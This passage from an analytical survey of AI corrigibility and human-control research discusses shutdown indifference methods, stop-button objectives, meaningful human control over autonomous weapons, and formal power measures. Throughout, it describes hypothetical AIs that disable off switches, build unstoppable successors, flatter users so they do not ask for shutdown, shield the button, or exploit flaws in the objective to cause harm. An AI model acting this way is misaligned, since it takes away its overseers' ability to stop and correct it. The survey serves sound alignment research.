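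However, the formula for caution is an average, so an AI can count as cautious even if shutting it down would do serious harm in some situations. If shutdown would leave people 10 better off in nine situations out of ten and 80 worse off in the tenth, the average is 9 − 8 = 1, and the AI counts as cautious even though people in the tenth situation would lose too much by switching it off. Applying the condition separately to each situation would fix this, but it would also rule out more AIs.

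A safe shutdown may also take more than cutting the AI's power. Carey and Everitt say that the AI should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. If the AI runs an electricity network, this could mean handing control to human operators, who would need to keep up their training.

### What an indifferent AI prepares for

In the building site example, utility indifference led the AI to write software that nobody could stop, and causal indifference led it to write software that halts. The two methods differ in a similar way when the AI builds a successor. Under utility indifference, as Carey and Everitt describe it, the AI makes its early decision D1 as if no shutdown request could come, so it builds a successor without an off switch if that design is slightly more productive. Under causal indifference, the AI also prepares for a shutdown request, so it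 gives the successor an off switch.

The same difference appears in the conditions under which each method provably works. Utility indifference requires that everything can still be shut down after any early decision the AI might favour, which excludes the successor problem by assumption. Causal indifference requires only that at least one obedient policy exists. It also yields full obedience, whereas utility indifference yields obedience only to requests that occur.

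Both methods also assume that an indifferent AI will keep the person vigilant, and Carey and Everitt give an example where it doesn't. A chatbot might flatter its users because longer conversations help with its task, and flattered users may also fail to ask for shutdown when they should. Indifference removes the incentive to flatter users in order to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't create an incentive to avoid flattery that has this side effect. Suppose continuing is worth 1 to half of all users and −3 to the other half, and flattery keeps half of the second group from asking for shutdown. The average value is then 1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = −1/4, which is worse than shutdown.

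*Corrigibility Transformation*, which dates from 2025, has a related method that can start from almost any goal. It gives the AI a free way to reject changes to its goal, including shutdown, and then removes the reason to use it. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to the AI and disabling its off switch would cost 5. The method scores each action by what it would be worth if the AI rejected all changes, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus, say 1, for accepting them:

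| Action | Rejects changes | Accepts changes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 100 | 101 |
| Disables the switch, then does the task | 95 | 96 |

The best option is to do the task, leave the switch alone and accept changes. The AI also plans only one step ahead and gets its score as soon as it has chosen, so a later shutdown does not reduce that score.

Since the scores assume that no change goes through, this method, like utility indifference, fails to account for successors. The paper extends the method so that the AI can also reject changes to every agent it creates, and to every agent those create. An unstoppable successor then protects nothing that the AI couldn't already protect without any loss. A large penalty for creating such successors removes any remaining advantage, such as being cheaper to train. But the designer has to specify in advance which actions create them, and the paper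 warns that a large penalty gives the AI a reason to look for technicalities.

In a small simulated world, agents had to reach a goal past tiles that could shut them down, some legitimately and some not. The agents were meant to disable only the illegitimate tiles. Agents trained with the transformed goal did so at a high rate, and agents trained in other ways almost never did. However, the method addresses only obedience, one of Carey and Everitt's three conditions. Whether an agent meets the other two, vigilance and caution, depends on the goal the designer started with.

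### Who knows what the person wants?

Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that produces a shutdown instructable AI whenever one is possible. The AI maximises its reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. They explain that this doesn't solve the problem, because vigilance and caution refer to U, the person's true utility function, and corrigibility was meant to protect people when the designer gets U wrong. A designer who knew U could build an AI to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions.

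They suggest ways to approximate the two conditions without knowing U. To help people stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, or researchers could look inside an AI for signs that it is lying. To make the AI cautious, designers could reward it for actions with small or reversible effects. It is an open question how close these methods come to ensuring vigilance with probability 1.

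The problem is smaller, but still there, for someone who wants to measure control rather than build an AI. A tester can estimate obedience without knowing U, by issuing shutdown requests and checking what is still running. But to measure vigilance, the tester has to know what was good for the person in order to tell whether they failed to request shutdown when they should have. The vigilance condition also assumes that the person draws the right conclusions from what they know, which partly idealizes them. Non-obstruction considers many utility functions, so it doesn't require a single true one, but the tester has to predict how the person would behave under each.

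*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also from 2025, objects that earlier work relies on an explicit human utility function. In its basic model, an AI can act at once, shut itself off, or wait for a person to say "on" or "off". Neither the AI nor the person sees the whole situation. The AI gets separate scores for waiting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large irreversible effects, and doing the task, in that order of priority. The scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on any of the others. The paper proves that the best policy for such an AI is to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, and say only true things.

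This doesn't ensure that people benefit. The paper proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, so an AI can defer to people and leave them worse off, or benefit them without deferring. The paper shows that its own design is beneficial by assuming vigilance and caution and then applying Carey and Everitt's result. This is still some progress, because the AI can defer to a person without knowing what is good for them. But the person now has to supply the vigilance that Carey and Everitt expected the AI to ensure. Honest messages from the AI help with this only if the person reads and understands them.

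The paper also replaces certainty with a limit on the stakes, assuming that the person can never gain or lose more than some amount B from the task. If the task is worth g on average when no safety failure occurs, people are no worse off on average as long as the probability of failure is at most g/(B + g). With a worst loss of 100 and an average gain of 1, the highest acceptable probability is 1/101, or about 1%. This is less strict than Carey and Everitt's theorem, which puts no upper limit on losses, but someone has to know B, and B may be very large for the most powerful AIs.

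Checking the failure rate may be difficult too. The paper proves that if an attacker can modify the AI, no general procedure can determine whether the modified AI will ever violate corrigibility. However, a procedure can check for violations over a fixed number of steps.

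## Responding to human reasons: the tracking and tracing conditions

Carey and Everitt's conditions rely on someone asking for shutdown when they should, but some machines act too quickly or too far away for that. Once launched, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. The debate over such weapons produced a different account, in which control depends on whether a system responds to human *reasons*.

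According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapon systems. The group's principle was that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so morally responsible for them. Also in 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, agreed to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons. These took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

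Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe three worries behind the principle. Robots may be unable to tell fighters from civilians. It may be wrong to let any machine decide who dies, however good it is. And there may be a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does something terrible and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

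Suppose an autonomous drone kills civilians. Neither the programmers nor the commander who launched it chose the target, and the programmers may not have foreseen the attack. It also makes little sense to punish the drone. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not use such weapons, because in a just war there must be someone we can hold responsible for the deaths.

Having a human "in the loop" doesn't ensure that someone can be held responsible for the outcome. A person whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on may know too little to be blamed for what the button does.

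### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments still haven't settled what kind of human control to require, and they can accept the same wording while disagreeing about what it means. The group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to a UN transcript. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". ThePrint, an Indian news site, described this as a measure to ensure that weapons that choose and attack targets on their own comply with the law of armed conflict. But in another UN transcript, Turkey states for the record that such wording sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

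The Convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the Convention decides by consensus of all 128 parties. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Government experts will recommend whether they should be as they draft them, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately.

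### A way of deciding that responds to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to define "meaningful human control" precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They started from guidance control, which, according to Fischer and Ravizza, a person can have without being able to act otherwise. Guidance control requires that the mechanism leading to a person's action respond to reasons and be the person's own.

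A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, a person using it would recognise strong reasons for or against an action and act on them. Suppose someone with agoraphobia sees a person in the street who needs help and knows they should go out, but the phobia keeps them indoors. They recognise the reason but can't act on it, so they lack guidance control.

A mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly judge them for it. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has chosen to decide that way and is still responsible for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons belong to someone else.

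The first condition is a counterfactual about the mechanism, or way of deciding, rather than the outcome. We ask what that mechanism would do if there were strong reasons to act differently, whether or not the person could bring that situation about. Frankfurt's Jones can therefore have guidance control, because his own deliberation would have responded to reasons, and Black, who was waiting to intervene, is not part of that deliberation.

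Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include machines. When a commander uses a drone, the mechanism consists of the commander, the drone and whatever connects them. On this account, the blocker, unlike Black, is part of the mechanism through which the person acts. That mechanism would continue the project despite strong reasons to stop, so the person lacks guidance control over the project even if their own thinking is sound.

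### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to explain what it takes for a machine to respond to reasons. Suppose you leave the room during a Wimbledon final that Federer is about to win against Nadal. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. You come back, see him win and switch off the television. Play then resumes and he wins. Your belief that he is this year's champion is true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't *know* it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. Nozick holds that a belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the truth, meaning that you would hold it if it were true and wouldn't if it were false.

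A weapon under meaningful human control must track the facts, so that it would register children at the target if they were there and would not if they weren't. It must also track the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.

We can write the second requirement in the notation for interventions. Let R be the action that the relevant reasons favour and A the action the system takes. Then tracking requires that

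A = stop under do(R = stop), and A = continue under do(R = continue)

We change R by changing whatever gives rise to the reasons, such as whether children are nearby. The system doesn't have to be perfect, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for a given use. Designers can also change the surroundings, since a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still meet the condition on a road without them.

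A system that tracks reasons should also ignore what is irrelevant. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, give the example of a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. Good results don't prove that a system is tracking the right thing. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, an image classifier correctly labelled photographs of wolves and huskies, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

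### When the order and the reasons disagree

Suppose a commander can order a drone to attack a weapons depot or to hold fire, and the reasons favour attacking only if there are no children nearby. We can compare three drone designs. The first obeys the order. The second ignores the order and attacks whenever there are no children nearby. The third attacks only if it is ordered to and there are no children nearby.

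| Order | Children nearby? | Obeys the order | Ignores the order, checks for children | Needs an order and checks for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Attack | Yes | Attacks | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Hold fire | No | Holds fire | Attacks | Holds fire |
| Hold fire | Yes | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |

Suppose the commander is careless and orders an attack without checking. With the first drone, the order is a but-for cause of the attack, and the capacity from order to outcome is one bit. But the drone attacks whether or not there are children nearby, so it fails the tracking condition. If there are children near one depot in ten, the outcome is right nine times in ten, but only by luck.

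The second drone is like the preference-reader. It responds perfectly to whether children are nearby, but no order affects it. Most people would object to the third row of the table, where it attacks after the commander has told it to hold fire. A defender of tracking can answer that an order to hold fire is itself a relevant reason, in which case only the third drone passes.

Even with the third drone, tracking is not the same as dependence on the order. When children are nearby, the drone holds fire whatever the commander says, so the commander has no control over whether it attacks in the situations where an attack would be wrong. By the but-for test this is a loss of control, but most people would want it.

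Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to people and machines together. The first drone, which obeys its commander, can therefore also be part of a system that tracks reasons, if the commander watches the camera and calls off the attack when children appear. As with shutdown instructability, whether the same machine passes can depend on who is using it.

If the only relevant reason is what the person wants, the preference-reader tracks it perfectly, and the obedient system passes if 90% reliability is enough. The other four test systems fail because the successor-builder, the blocker and the persuader don't respond to what the person wants, and the inverter responds in the wrong direction.

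### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets two requirements:

1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The tracing condition is named for cases in which responsibility goes back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we trace the crash to the decision to drink before driving. With machines, responsibility may go back to someone other than the user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots who rely on automatic collision avoidance. A pilot who didn't check the system before the flight may be responsible if it later prevents him from doing what he should. If the designers made it impossible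 to check, they may be responsible instead.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Even if everyone has good intentions, nobody meets the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap.

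This bears on a dispute about when a person must make the decision. Peter Asaro and others hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that the commander need only follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control early and from a distance, but they doubt that following a procedure ensures understanding. The commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could take it over.

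One objection is that tracing only finds someone to blame after an accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. But its two requirements mention only understanding. An engineer might fully understand a blocker and accept that people will hold her responsible for it, yet have no way to stop it once it is running. The reply works only if tracing also requires the power to act. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, interprets tracing this way, saying that the responsible person must have suitable training and that the system must make it technically feasible for them to act.

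However, the power to act is not enough without understanding. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a hiring manager who rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited AI system recommended it. Herbert doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women, and its reasoning is hidden from him. He had the final say, so his decision was a but-for cause of the rejection. But Kozlovski reports an argument by Baum and colleagues that he isn't accountable for the discrimination, because he had no access to the real reason for the recommendation. Tracing would then have to lead to someone else, such as a developer who could have discovered the bias.

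### From turning the wheel to getting home safely

The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count, such as those of an operator, a designer or a legislature. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed ordering reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. Calvert (2025) explains in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that "distal" reasons are about why a system adopts a strategy and "proximal" reasons are about how it carries the strategy out. For a car, the intention to brake is proximal and the plan to drive home is more distal. Traffic laws and a society's values are more distal still.

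The two philosophers developed the scale for dual-mode cars, which can drive themselves in some conditions but need a human ready to take over. In 2016, a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. The driver didn't brake, and the crash killed him. If he had braked in time, the car would have slowed down. It was therefore responsive to his proximal reasons, and by the but-for test he could have prevented the crash.

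But the driver also wanted to arrive safely, and the car didn't respond adequately to that more distal reason. It failed to detect the lorry, and it had failed earlier to detect that the driver was no longer ready to intervene, when it could have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase people's meaningful control, if it makes the system respond better to their reasons.

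Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale puts reasons in order but doesn't settle which should take priority. One simple rule they give for a car is to respond to the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. The car would not let its driver swerve into oncoming traffic. But the same rule could also produce a blocker. If an employee tells an AI to stop a project and the company's long-term plan is to finish it, the AI would ignore the employee. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio recognise that other rules could favour proximal reasons and give users more control, but such rules also give users more freedom to cause accidents.

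*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents and notes that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly but not distal ones. Suppose someone asks an agent to reduce a company's storage costs and approves each deletion it proposes. The agent deletes exactly those files, and the company then discovers it has no backups left. Every step depended on a human choice, but the result defeated the purpose of the work.

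### Reasons people have and reasons that move them

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't comply with the laws of war. They consider both conditions met, because the weapon responds to her reasons and she is clearly to blame. They think meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

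Whether that verdict is right depends on which sense of "reason" is meant, an ambiguity Herman Veluwenkamp pointed out in 2022. A *motivating* reason is the reason someone acts on, usually a belief together with a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Suppose the driver of a self-driving car wants to get home and believes the bridge ahead is open, but it has collapsed. Her motivating reasons favour driving on and her normative reasons favour turning round, so the car can't respond to both.

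Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons. Theories like Fischer and Ravizza's are meant to explain why people acting under hypnosis or an irresistible addiction lack control. Such people act on motivating reasons, since an addict wants the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy the craving. But they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If an account of meaningful human control relies on these theories for support, it has to use the same kind of reason. On this reading, the unlawful commander's weapon seems to fail the tracking condition, because it doesn't respond to the strong reasons against the attack.

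This creates a problem for anyone who wants tracking to identify who is responsible. According to classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same moral reason, which is to bring about as much happiness as possible. The operator's reasons are then also the designer's reasons, so finding out which reasons a system tracks can't tell us which of the two is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out:

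- Deny that moral reasons are the same for everyone, which rules out many ethical theories.
- Return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, and give up the support of the theories of responsibility.
- Let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

He prefers the third. This is a sensible division of labour, but it makes tracking less relevant to *human* control. A drone that always did the right thing, and that nobody could influence, would track normative reasons perfectly. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals and values. When a system tracks motivating reasons, the outcome still depends on what some person believes and wants, but when it tracks normative reasons, the outcome may depend only on the facts. Tracing then has to supply the connection to people, and the example of the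 engineer with the blocker shows that this connection may be no more than understanding.

Kozlovski adds the difficulty that reasons of either kind don't always favour a single action. Suppose an AI has to choose between two job applicants, one with more experience and one with more original ideas, and neither is better overall. If it picks the first, we can't say it followed the reasons, because they didn't determine which applicant to pick. Kozlovski argues that such cases threaten tracing as well as tracking, because someone who has to answer for the choice can explain why both applicants were acceptable, but not why the first got the job. An obvious remedy is to let a person choose, but the outcome then depends on a person's decision again, so responding to reasons can't fully replace responding to people.

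### Making the conditions testable

Critics have long complained that meaningful human control offers no clear route to application. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to provide one by listing four properties that designers can work towards:

1. The people and the AI have an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where the system *ought* to operate as well as where it can.
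2. The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations.
3. A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between the AI's actions and those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property adds the power to act, which the original tracing condition left out. In one scenario, a car can usually complete a whole trip by itself, and its manufacturer emphasises this in advertising. The driver must still stay alert at all times, but the car doesn't check whether they do. Such a driver may have more responsibility than they can fulfil. The properties came from structured brainstorming, so they are design goals, not measurements.

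Some researchers have tried to measure the conditions. Calvert describes a "cascade" model, developed with colleagues in 2024, that scores tracing by how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. Suryana and colleagues (2025) applied both conditions to interviews with 103 Tesla users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that they found gaps between what users expected and what happened, and that people followed the required procedures inconsistently. Their method shows where control breaks down but doesn't give an overall score.

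*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines how well measurements of behaviour agree with questionnaire responses in partially automated driving. In one arrangement, drivers take over completely by applying force to the steering wheel. The comparison is worth making because the factory inspectors in Douer and Meyer's experiments judged their own contribution poorly.

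Interviews and questionnaires can't show what a system would have done if the reasons had been different. To test that directly, we could give a drone the same order in many simulated attacks, vary only whether there are children nearby, and calculate

P(holds fire | do(children nearby)) − P(holds fire | do(no children nearby))

With the order fixed at "attack", the obedient drone scores 0 and the other two score 1. A drone that attacked only when there were children nearby would score −1. But the score covers only the reasons the tester thought to vary, so a drone could score 1 and still fire on soldiers who were trying to surrender.

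## What happens when an AI is told to maximize human control

Gaps in a measure of control may do little harm while people use it only to compare systems. They matter more if designers make the measure an AI's goal, because the AI then has a reason to find every way to raise the score, including ways nobody meant to reward. Researchers have proposed several such goals since 2021 and have themselves given some of the clearest accounts of what goes wrong.

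### Rewarding an AI for stopping when people try to stop it

In *Stop button* (2021), tailcalled, the critic of policy-modification corrigibility, suggested scoring an AI on two imagined situations at once:

U = B under do(H = stop) + V under do(H = continue)

H is whether anyone tries to press the stop button. B is 1 if the button gets pressed and the AI shuts down soon afterwards, and 0 otherwise. V is how well the AI does its original task. To score well, the AI has to be ready to stop if people try to stop it, and to do its task well if they don't.

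With made-up numbers, where finishing the task is worth 1, its options might look like this:

| What the AI does | B if people try to stop it | V if nobody tries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task and leaves the button alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Disables the button, then does the task | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Presses the button itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Persuades people not to press, then does the task | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
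| Gives the task to drones that have no button | 1 | 1.01 | 2.01 |

The AI has no incentive to persuade or manipulate people into pressing the button or leaving it alone, because the two interventions set what people try to do regardless of what the AI says.

The last row shows the proposal's main weakness, which tailcalled pointed out in the original post. When people press the button, the AI stops but its drones continue. The AI still gets full marks for stopping, because B covers only the AI itself. Using drones even has a slight advantage, because the delegated work would carry on if an accident set off the button when nobody wanted to press it.

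The formula is very close to causal indifference, and one commenter noted that it resembles Jessica Taylor's earlier work. However, the shutdown score in the building site example penalised machines that kept going, and B has no such penalty. If B also required every subagent to stop, as in Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown, the AI would lose a whole point because of the drones. But tailcalled also noticed that an AI could arrange to restart after shutting down, so it would get credit for stopping and still be free to return to its task.

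Maximizing the score would also have odd side effects. The AI would watch people closely for any sign that they wanted to press the button. It would try to keep them alive, because they have to be alive to try to press it, but it might keep them in conditions worse than death. And it would have no reason to please them to avoid being stopped, because it acts as if its behaviour didn't affect whether they wanted to stop it.

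### Monday and Tuesday

A commenter called So8res objected with a story. On Monday the AI's task is going badly, and the point for stopping looks easier to get. The AI could frighten people into pressing the button, but it doesn't, because the formula doesn't count a wish that the AI caused. On Tuesday the task leads it to build machinery that will kill everyone. People are horrified and want to stop it, but their wish also has ordinary causes, so the formula doesn't count it either, and the AI locks the doors and shields the button. So8res could not see how the AI could have a reason to obey on Tuesday without also having a reason to frighten people on Monday.

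tailcalled replied by describing how the AI would be trained. It would practise in simulated worlds, in some of which people try to stop it whatever it does, while in the others they never try. An AI that locks its doors does badly in the first kind of world. It can tell which kind it is in only by watching people, so it learns to shut down when they reach for the button. Frightening people achieves nothing, because in training it never changes what they do.

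So8res answered that real people *do* react to what an AI does. A capable AI would soon notice this and realise that it had left its training worlds, so there would be little reason to expect its training to hold. Other people could also exploit the belief the AI was acting on, for example by winning money from it with a bet that people will want to shut it down as soon as it starts behaving in a frightening way.

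After a long exchange, So8res agreed that the idea had some merit. An AI that assumes it can't affect whether people want to stop it has no reason to hide that its aims conflict with theirs. This is an advantage, but it lasts only as long as the AI keeps making that false assumption.

tailcalled conceded more in a follow-up that December, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*. The approach might still work for a stop button, because the AI shuts down at the first sign that anyone wants it to, before it can learn much about how people react. It breaks down when people need to keep giving instructions.

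In the example, an AI orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, the group is supposed to get a particular food, and people mention it at random moments. The AI is rewarded for serving that food, so it listens to what they say. At a real meetup, people object to a food just after the AI suggests it. This could be a coincidence the first time, but if it keeps happening, the best explanation is that people are reacting to the AI. Their words are then no longer evidence about which food will earn the reward, so the AI has no reason to listen.

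More training would not help much. Suppose that in one training exchange out of ten, an objection happens to come right after a suggestion. Ten such exchanges in a row would occur once in ten billion sequences, so training would almost never penalise an AI that stopped listening after the tenth objection. tailcalled wrote that the approach gets "exponentially worse" with continuous control.

This is a problem when the formula is used as a goal, but less of a problem when it is used as a test. A tester can have someone press the button, or have everyone leave it alone, and record what happens. The result doesn't depend on the AI believing anything false about why people act as they do.

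### Power as the difference a person's actions make

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed a measure that keeps people's wishes and their actions apart. A person has power, on this account, to the extent that things turn out better by their own values *because* their actions come from those values. For a person with values v in circumstances x,

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

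where v(d) is how good outcome d is according to v, and E is the average. To calculate it, we draw a second set of values, v′, at random. In both terms, anything the AI can pick up about the person apart from their actions, such as their body language, reflects v′. In the first term the person acts as someone with values v would, which leads to outcome d. In the second they act as someone with values v′ would, which leads to d′. We judge both outcomes by v. Since only the action differs between the two terms, the person gets credit only for what their actions achieve. Averaging over possible values v gives their overall power, which depends on the distribution we draw the values from.

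Harms's example is Queen Alice, whose servants bring her food. On a scale from −100 to 100, she rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two foods 15% of the time.

She gets pizza with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645, and cake or broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. Her average result is

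0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5

If she ordered according to randomly chosen values, each food would be equally likely, and her average result would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3 ≈ 13.3. Her local power is therefore 44.5 − 13.3 ≈ 31. With servants who always bring what she orders, her average result rises to 70 and her local power to about 57.

If the servants ignore her orders but infer her favourite food from her body language and bring it, in real life she would get pizza at every meal. But her local power would be 0, because in the formula her body language reflects v′ in both terms and her orders have no effect, which makes the two terms equal.

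The measure also does well on the six test systems, giving a positive score only to the obedient one. None of the earlier measures does this. Suppose each outcome is worth 1 to a person who wants it and 0 to one who doesn't. With the obedient system, people get the result they want 90% of the time. If their instructions reflected random values, they would get it 50% of the time, so their power is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With the inverter, it is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The successor-builder, the blocker and the preference-reader score 0 because instructions don't change the result. The persuader also scores 0 because the person says "continue" 95% of the time, whichever outcome they want.

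Harms wanted an AI to increase people's power by this measure, subject to a penalty for changing their values. Such an AI would wait for orders even if it was almost certain what they would be. If it knew that Alice wanted it switched off, it would still wait for her to say so, because shutting down early would leave it unable to respond to anything else she might have said. But Harms noted that an AI that gave equal weight to every moment in a person's life might be reluctant to shut down at all, since that would deprive the person's future self of an obedient assistant. He suggested giving the most weight to the person's power in the present.

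### How the formula rewards doing harm

Harms warned from the start that his formula was certainly wrong in some ways. In 2025 he reported that an AI maximising it could ruin the world.

An AI can learn what someone wants from their order and from other evidence of their wishes. In the formula's first term, these two sources usually conflict, because the order reflects v and the other evidence reflects v′. In the second term they always match, because both reflect v′. The problem is that the formula subtracts the second term, so the AI's score goes up if outcomes are terrible whenever wishes and orders match.

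A simplified version of Alice's palace shows the size of the effect. Suppose a queen is equally likely to prefer pizza, cake or broccoli. Her favourite is worth 1 to her, the other two foods are worth 0 and poison is worth −10. Her order always reveals what she likes, but her servants can also tell from her face.

Obedient servants always bring what the queen orders, so the first term is 1. In the second term they bring a randomly chosen food, which is her favourite one time in three. Her power is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

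Other servants bring what she orders if her face and her order conflict, and poison her if they match. There are two cases:

- One time in three, v and v′ are the same. The servants serve poison in both terms, so the result is −10 − (−10) = 0, and the poisoning costs them nothing.
- Two times in three, v and v′ differ. In the first term her face and her order conflict, so she gets her favourite, worth 1. In the second they match, so she gets poison, worth −10. The difference is 11.

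The average is 2/3 × 11 ≈ 7.3, eleven times the obedient servants' score. But the formula rewards obedience only in situations that almost never happen. A real queen's face and orders match, so she would be poisoned at every meal.

Harms considered two repairs. One is to drop the second term and maximise E[v(d)] alone. The obedient servants then score 1 and the poisoners score 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 10 ≈ −2.7. But the penalty shrinks as the number of possible values grows, because v and v′ match less often. With a thousand kinds of queen instead of three, the poisoners would score 0.989, just below the obedient servants. Harms had a different worry, that an AI given an ambiguous order would serve whatever values are most typical. If most possible goals are easier to achieve with more resources, the AI might then seize power while waiting for the person to explain what they meant.

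The other repair draws a third set of values, so that wishes and orders usually conflict in the second term too. In the palace example, the obedient servants again score 2/3 and the poisoners about 0.44. This version is more complicated and still has a minus sign. It can reward an AI for serving one person in a way that would be terrible by other people's values, a danger Harms had noticed in the original formula. He also didn't think it captured what power means.

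He found the flaw while working through a toy problem, and none of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed it. He abandoned the formula except as a cautionary tale, and advised extreme care about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values. An overlooked flaw matters in any measure used as a goal, because an AI that maximises the measure may find the flaw before its designers do. It matters less in testing, where the formula still ranks the six systems sensibly because none of them was designed to exploit it.

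### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal is a set of states of the world that the person might want to reach. For each goal g, the AI estimates the probability V(g) that the person would reach it if they had that goal, given their limited information and reasoning ability and how others are likely to behave. Their power, in bits, is

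W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum is over all possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that gives extra weight to reliability. Heitzig and Potham use ζ = 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, can reach any of four outcomes with probability 1/2, which gives log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

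Applying the formula to the attainable utilities of the six test systems gives quite different results from Harms's measure:

| System | Harms's power | Heitzig and Potham's power, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Successor-builder | 0 | 0 |
| Preference-reader | 0 | 1 |
| Persuader | 0 | −0.14 |
| Blocker | 0 | 0 |
| Inverter | −0.4 | −5.64 |

The preference-reader gets the best score because people always reach their goal, even though nothing they say has any effect. Heitzig and Potham designed their AI to avoid this case. It neither knows nor guesses what anyone wants, so it can help people only by making many different goals easier to reach. A person who had noticed the inverter's pattern would have 0.70 bits with it, the same as with the obedient system.

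One test used a small simulated world with one robot and one person, who was behind a locked door. The robot had no information about where the person wanted to go, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. It had no instructions to do any of this, and each step increased the number of places the person could reach. This is a good demonstration that an AI can be helpful without guessing anyone's goal, but it was an easy case because opening the door didn't make any goal harder to reach.

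### Sharing power between people and over time

An AI that affects many people needs a way to compare gains for some with losses for others. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derive one from a list of requirements. For instance, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total, and adding an all-powerful person to the population should leave it unchanged. These lead to the formula

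P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

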